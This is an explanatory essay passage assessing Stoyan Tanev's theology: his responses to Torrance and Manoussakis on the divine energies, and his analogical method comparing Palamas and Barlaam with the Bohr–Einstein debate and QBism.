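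The first reply answers the charge about mediating forces, but it is a weaker answer to Torrance's deeper concern, which was knowledge of God as Father, Son and Spirit. If all three persons share one energy, knowing that energy doesn't by itself explain how people come to know three distinct persons. The warning about necessity is a criticism of Torrance's wording more than of his beliefs, since he said plainly that God is free to do new things. Tanev also quotes a passage where Torrance accurately describes the energies as inseparable from God's being and grants that the distinction is meant to protect God's transcendence.

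Tanev suggests that Torrance neglected the divine energies because he relied too much on theology from before the Council of Chalcedon in 451, when the Church had not yet fully worked out its terms for person, nature and activity. He also connects this neglect with Torrance's neglect of quantum mechanics. Tanev calls the connection a "correlation", and one man's opinions on two subjects can't show much more than that. The explanation from terminology fits Zizioulas poorly, because he built his theology around the concept of the person and still doubted the distinction between God's essence and energies.

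### Manoussakis on Augustine and Palamas

John Manoussakis, an Orthodox priest and philosopher, wanted to reconcile Palamas with Augustine (354–430), the most influential theologian of the Latin West. The two theologians seem to disagree about the theophanies, God's appearances in the Old Testament, such as the burning bush. Earlier Fathers had said that it was the Son who appeared. Augustine's opponents used this to argue that the Son was visible by nature and therefore inferior to the Father. Augustine responded that readers usually can't tell which person of the Trinity appeared, and that angels had produced the sights and sounds.

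Manoussakis made his case in a 2010 article that became a chapter of his book *For the Unity of All* (2015). He reasons that people have bodies, so God must use physical things to show himself to them, as he did by becoming human in Christ. When Augustine wrote that God appeared through something created, he may have meant only that the event was real and that people could see and hear it. Palamas would have agreed, since he was defending the reality of such experiences against Barlaam. Manoussakis compares a revelation to van Gogh's style, which is not a physical thing but is visible only in the paint. He uses the term "indication", from phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience), for a sign in which the thing it points to is actually present.

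Manoussakis also objects that when Palamas says "the divine energies" appeared to Moses, he doesn't answer the question of who appeared.

Tanev rejects nearly all of this in *Created and Uncreated Light in Augustine and Gregory Palamas* (2018), published in the theological journal Analogia. His best evidence is Augustine's own summary, in which the angels either acted themselves or used created materials to make symbols of God. That is hard to read as a claim only about reality. He also answers the charge that Orthodox readers impose Palamas's categories on Augustine by pointing out that Athanasius relied on the contrast between created and uncreated before Augustine wrote.

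Tanev addresses the question of who appeared by comparing God's energies to a knock at the door. People who hear a knock learn that someone is there through that person's activity, but they ask "Who is it?", not how the sound reached them. In the same way, Palamas can say both that God appears through his energies and that it is Christ who appears. The comparison is a convincing reply to the complaint about Palamas.

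He is also right about another of Manoussakis's comparisons, which Tanev's years in photonics equipped him to judge. Manoussakis argued that light can pass through a window only because its nature differs from that of glass, and that what appears through creation must likewise be uncreated. Tanev points out that light and glass are both created, and that one beam of light can pass through another. But he then faults Manoussakis for drawing conclusions about the uncreated from created things, although his own comparison, a knock at the door, also relies on a created thing. If that comparison is acceptable as an illustration, so is the painting.

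Manoussakis remarks that he knows of no passage where Palamas calls the earthquakes or thunder of the Old Testament "uncreated". If these were created, then even for Palamas a theophany could include created things, which would bring him closer to Augustine. Tanev responds that this resembles the position of Gregory Akindynos, another opponent of Palamas, who thought that people share only in created energies. That doesn't fully answer Manoussakis, because the resemblance doesn't settle whether the thunder was created. Tanev could accept that it was created and still insist that the light on Tabor was uncreated.

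Tanev and Manoussakis probably disagree less about the body than either suggests. Palamas wrote that the light was accessible to the senses and yet beyond them, which allows for the bodily experience Manoussakis wants. But Palamas also thought that the Spirit had to change the apostles' eyes before they could see it, and Tanev is right that Manoussakis gives this too little weight.

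## How does he compare Orthodox theology with physics?

Tanev mostly compares how theologians and physicists know things, not what they know. Neither a theologian speaking about God nor a physicist speaking about an electron can observe the subject as it is in itself, and both have to describe it in words invented for ordinary things. Tanev developed his method, which he calls the Analogical Comparative Theological Approach (ACTA), over about a decade, beginning with the word "energy".

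### From one word to a method

In his 2009 article, Tanev hoped that physicists would learn something from how Orthodox theologians think about knowledge. This would reverse the usual attempts to explain the mysteries of faith scientifically, which he considered unsuccessful. He expected many believers to find the comparison "irrelevant and useless", since a life of faith doesn't need additional reasons, but thought others would find it rewarding.

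Tanev uses "analogical isomorphism", a term from the Canadian Jesuit philosopher Bernard Lonergan. An isomorphism is a match between two structures. A heart and a central-heating pump have no materials in common, but both circulate a fluid. Tanev studies how a concept or relationship works in its own field before looking for similarities and differences. In 2009 he compared the relationship between essence and energy in theology with the one in physics, and ended with fourteen observations that he thought needed more work.

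His 2012 thesis, *Богословието на божиите енергии*, continued the comparison. By his 2017 book, Tanev had concluded that theology and physics meet at quantum physics, where choosing words is itself a problem. In a 2018 article, he added a second method, comparative theology, and arrived at ACTA.

A comparative theologian stays committed to their own religion and studies another closely to understand their own faith better, not to decide which religion is true. Klaus von Stosch, whose principles Tanev follows, adds that the comparison needs a "third position", a concrete problem that challenges both traditions from outside. For example, a Christian and a Muslim might each ask what modern cosmology means for their belief in creation.

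Tanev applied ACTA in two articles for the theological journal *Analogia*, *Exploring Analogy of Debates to Approach the Encounter* (2021) and *Apophaticism in Orthodox Theology and the Apophaticization of Quantum Physics* (2024). The second appeared in volume 21, *Physics & Theology*, which he apparently edited with Christopher Knight, who has written several books on Orthodoxy and science.

In the 2021 article, he explains how he adapted comparative theology by replacing one of the two religions with physics. The third position has to matter to both fields. In the cosmology example, the shared problem is creation, and the Christian doctrine is compared with the scientific theory of how the universe began.

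This is a substantial change. Christians and Muslims both have beliefs about prayer and salvation, so they can learn from each other about these subjects. Physics includes no such beliefs, so a theologian can learn from it mainly about how to acquire knowledge and put it into words, which are the subjects of both Analogia articles.

### Energy in physics and energy in God

In physics, energy is a quantity that people can calculate. For a falling ball, ignoring air resistance, it is

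E = mgh + ½mv²

where m is the ball's mass, g the strength of gravity, h its height and v its speed. As the ball falls, the first term shrinks and the second grows by the same amount, so the total stays the same. In the nineteenth century, as Tanev notes, the concept of energy brought heat, light and electricity into a single framework with mechanics. Yet he quotes the physicist Richard Feynman as saying that physicists "have no knowledge of what energy 'is'". They know how to calculate it and what it does.

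Orthodox theologians similarly claim to know God by what he does and not by what he is. The likeness is loose, since Feynman's remark would apply about as well to mass or electric charge. Tanev found a closer likeness in the quantum physics of Niels Bohr, in which physicists know a quantum object only through its effects on instruments, such as the click of a detector. The object in itself corresponds to God's essence, and the clicks to his energies.

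The likeness is limited because the divine energies, unlike the energy of an electron, are uncreated, so nobody can measure them in joules or use them up. People also come to know the two in different ways. Physicists who use the same apparatus will get the same statistics. People can prepare by prayer and good works to see the divine light that Palamas defended, but no procedure guarantees that they will see it. Tanev acknowledges this difference when he contrasts "Divinely revealed knowledge" with the physicist's active engagement with nature.

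Tanev also accepts a rule that limits the comparison much further. He cites John Romanides, who taught that nothing in the created world is like God. People may give God a name taken from creation only if they also deny it, so they can call him both light and darkness, because he is beyond light. By this rule, quantum physics can't describe God and can only provide another example of people trying to speak about something their words don't fit.

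### Two debates about knowledge

In the 2021 article, Tanev's third position pairs the debate between Palamas and Barlaam with the debate between Albert Einstein and Bohr.

Palamas and Barlaam began on the same side, both rejecting the Filioque. This was the Western addition to the creed, by which the Holy Spirit proceeds from the Son as well as the Father. In treatises of 1335, Barlaam argued that the Latin proofs of this doctrine failed by Aristotle's standards. He reasoned that a strict demonstration has to start from the essence of its subject, and nobody knows God's essence. A weaker, "dialectical" argument has to start from something both sides accept, and he held that the two churches didn't agree about the Spirit.

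This argument would rule out Orthodox demonstrations as well as Latin ones. Palamas answered that theologians can reason from God's energies, such as his life, wisdom and providence, because people share in these. The dispute then widened. Barlaam held that people come to know God by reasoning from created things, and that God had enlightened pagan philosophers as well as the Church Fathers. Palamas thought that such reasoning could produce true statements about God, but that the monks who saw the divine light had met God himself.

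Tanev tells this story as a supporter of Palamas. He writes that Barlaam "pretended" to be a great interpreter of an earlier theologian, and he describes several of Barlaam's opinions using Palamas's attacks on them. He admits that his accounts of the debates are partly subjective and may miss relevant points.

Einstein and Bohr argued from 1927 until Einstein's death in 1955, and their main disagreement came to be whether quantum mechanics is complete. Physicists describe a particle by a wave function, ψ, and Max Born proposed in 1926 that its square gives a probability:

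P(x) = |ψ(x)|²

Here P(x) is the probability, per unit of length, of finding the particle near the point x when a physicist measures its position. The formula doesn't show where the particle was before the measurement.

Tanev borrows a comparison from the science writer Philip Ball. If a radar gun shows that a tennis ball is moving at 100 miles an hour, everyone assumes that the ball already had that speed before it was measured. On Bohr's view, physicists can't assume this about a quantum object's properties, because they belong to the whole experiment and not to the object alone. A quantum object appears as a wave in one experiment and as a particle in another.

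Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle's position and speed can be fixed together:

Δx · Δv ≥ ħ/2m

Δx and Δv are the spreads in position and velocity, m is the mass, and ħ is a very small constant of nature. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, the spread in velocity is at least about 580 kilometres a second. For a tennis ball, the minimum spread is far too small to notice.

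Einstein thought the probabilities reflected ignorance. He expected physicists to find "hidden variables", facts missing from the theory that would explain why the particle turned up in one place and not another. Bohr expected theories to improve but thought uncertainty would remain, because it was part of the nature of quantum objects.

In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published a thought experiment, now known as EPR, about two particles with a shared history. A physicist can measure the position of one particle and predict the position of the other without touching it, or do the same with velocity. They argued that the second particle must therefore have had both a position and a velocity all along, although quantum mechanics can't specify both.

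Later experiments confirmed that pairs of particles behave in this connected way. Tanev concludes that experiments have settled the fundamental issues in Bohr's favour, but this goes too far. The experiments are strong evidence against the kind of hidden variables Einstein wanted, in which nothing done to one particle can instantly affect another far away. They don't rule out hidden variables without this restriction, and some physicists still defend such a theory, which goes back to Louis de Broglie and David Bohm.

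The physicist N. P. Landsman, on whom Tanev relies for his account of the debate, writes that Einstein's standing as a critic of quantum mechanics has risen since about 1980, while Bohr's standing as an interpreter of it has fallen. He counts the response of Bohr's camp to EPR among the worst errors of judgement in the history of physics. Tanev reported these views in 2021, although he thought some recent criticism of Bohr was extremely biased.

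In the 2024 article, Tanev repeats Landsman's praise for Bohr's "extremely thoughtful and elegant" replies to Einstein but omits the exception Landsman made for the reply to EPR. A reader who sees only the later article will think Bohr's position is more secure than it is.

Landsman also links the dispute to theology. He took seriously Einstein's joke that Bohr was a "Talmudic philosopher" and compared Bohr with the medieval Jewish thinker Maimonides. Maimonides wrote that Moses asked to know both God's essence and his attributes, and that God granted only the second request, telling Moses that the attributes were his actions. Landsman compared Einstein with Spinoza, who accused those who called God unknowable of being content with ignorance. Tanev was pleased to find a physicist using an idea so close to the Orthodox distinction between essence and energies, and the comparison is his best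 example of theology helping to explain a dispute in physics.

Tanev never formally pairs the four men in his two debates, but his comparison puts Bohr close to Palamas, since both thought people know a hidden reality through its activity. A critic could put Bohr next to Barlaam instead. Barlaam also thought God's essence was unknowable, and he held that people know God only through created intermediaries, much as Bohr held that physicists know quantum objects only through instruments that they describe in everyday language. Barlaam thought the light on Mount Tabor was temporary, which makes it a little like a property that exists only in an experiment. Palamas's view that the light was eternal and existed before anyone saw it seems closer to Einstein's position.

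Neither pairing is obviously correct. Tanev could reply that he is comparing the issues, not the people, but then the comparison shows only that both debates were about the limits of knowledge, and it doesn't support Palamas's answer over Barlaam's.

### Apophaticism and QBism

In the 2024 article, Tanev discusses language rather than the debates. He distinguishes Orthodox apophaticism from the "negative theology" of the West, which describes God by saying what he is not, as in "God is not finite". In his view, Orthodox apophaticism goes beyond both affirming and denying things about God, because it rests on experience of him.

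Tanev sees something similar in the early quantum physicists. Werner Heisenberg recalled that Bohr tried to keep the words and pictures of classical physics without keeping their meanings. Physicists kept using "wave" and "particle" for things that were neither in the ordinary sense. Tanev calls this growing difficulty with words the "apophaticization" of quantum physics and thinks it has gone furthest in QBism.

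QBism is an interpretation of quantum mechanics developed by Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack. They treat a probability as one person's degree of belief, which that person could express as a bet. Since physicists use the wave function to calculate probabilities, QBists conclude that it too expresses a person's expectations and isn't a property of the particle. When a physicist detects a photon at one of two slits, the chance of finding it at the other drops to zero at once, which looks like an instant influence across space. QBists hold that nothing has happened at the other slit, because only the physicist's expectations have changed.

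Tanev's strongest evidence is that Fuchs used the word "apophatic" himself. In 2023 Fuchs likened the first phase of QBism to "a grand exercise in apophatic method" and summed it up as "We won't yet tell you what reality is, but what it is not." QBists had stopped counting the wave function as something real, and then did the same with quantum theory's other mathematical terms, one by one.

This shows that theologians aren't the only people who make the comparison. But Tanev calls striking items off a list negative theology, so by Tanev's definition Fuchs was describing the Western version. The word "yet" also suggests that Fuchs hopes to give a positive account of reality later, whereas an Orthodox theologian doesn't expect anyone to find a description of God's essence.

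Tanev would answer that QBism also has a positive side, which Fuchs calls "participatory realism". On this view, observers can't describe the world as if from outside, because their own actions help to bring about what they observe. Tanev sees a parallel in the Orthodox belief that people know God by union and participation, and he calls what the two have in common "apophatic realism". However, "participation" means very different things in the two fields. In QBism, anyone can participate by acting on the world and experiencing the result, whereas for Palamas participation is a gift from God that makes a person holy.

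Most physicists don't accept the ideas behind QBism. Tanev reports that most think science should not refer to the scientist's personal experience, and that the dominant view treats probabilities as objective facts about large numbers of similar systems. He relies heavily on the physicist David Mermin, an advocate of QBism who called it "by far the most interesting game in town". So when Tanev writes that quantum mechanics now suggests there is no reality independent of us, he is stating a conclusion of one disputed interpretation.

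He ends both articles by suggesting that the QBist idea of probability might help theologians think about prayer. A prayer expresses a person's own beliefs about the best future, and God may answer it with something else. Tanev expects this to sound strange to many Christians and grants that it needs more work. The main difficulty is that a prayer is a request, not a forecast, so a woman may pray for her father to recover while thinking it very unlikely that he will.

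### What a likeness can support

A similarity between two debates is not evidence for a claim about God or nature. If Bohr was right that physicists can't know an electron as it is in itself, it doesn't follow that God has an unknowable essence, or that God exists. Nor would a convincing defence of Palamas make hidden variables less likely. Two disputes can be similar because there are only so many ways to disagree about knowledge. Doctors who argue over whether to trust a scan or the patient's own account of pain are also choosing between indirect evidence and direct experience.

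Tanev quotes the philosopher of physics Michel Bitbol, who gives much the same warning about comparing electrons with people. Researchers have found that the mathematics of quantum theory also fits some human choices in which the order of the questions affects the answers. Bitbol comments that this implies "strictly nothing" about any deep similarity between electrons and people, and the same caution should apply to comparing electrons with God.

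Tanev would probably agree, at least in principle. He calls ACTA a "soft" method and writes that he isn't claiming a contribution to either theology or physics. He sets other scholars' insights side by side and invites readers to continue the comparison, hoping they will notice things they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good reply to anyone who accuses him of using physics to prove theology. It also fits the method's main strength, making unfamiliar ideas easier to understand. A physicist who has struggled with Bohr may more readily see how Palamas could call God unknowable and still claim to know him.

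But Tanev goes beyond this modest aim when he writes that quantum mechanics "needs to adopt explicitly an apophatic attitude to reality". To support this claim about what physicists should do, he would need to show that QBism explains quantum mechanics better than its rivals. The softness of ACTA also makes it hard to test, because the same scholar chooses the debates, describes them and judges how similar they are. Tanev regards this subjectivity as an advantage that leaves room for creativity. His comparison would be more convincing if he asked a physicist who rejects QBism, or a theologian who sympathises with Barlaam, to make it too.

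Tanev maintains that scholars could use ACTA to compare theology with any science, but his reasons for choosing quantum physics suggest that ACTA would work better for some sciences than for others. He argues that quantum physics has examined its own ways of knowing more sharply than any other science. Geologists, for example, rarely disagree about whether the properties they measure had definite values before measurement.

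He does not appear to have published a theological view of technology or artificial intelligence. *Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources* (Nicolaidis and Costache, 2025) cites only one of his works, his 2017 book, as background on science and faith.
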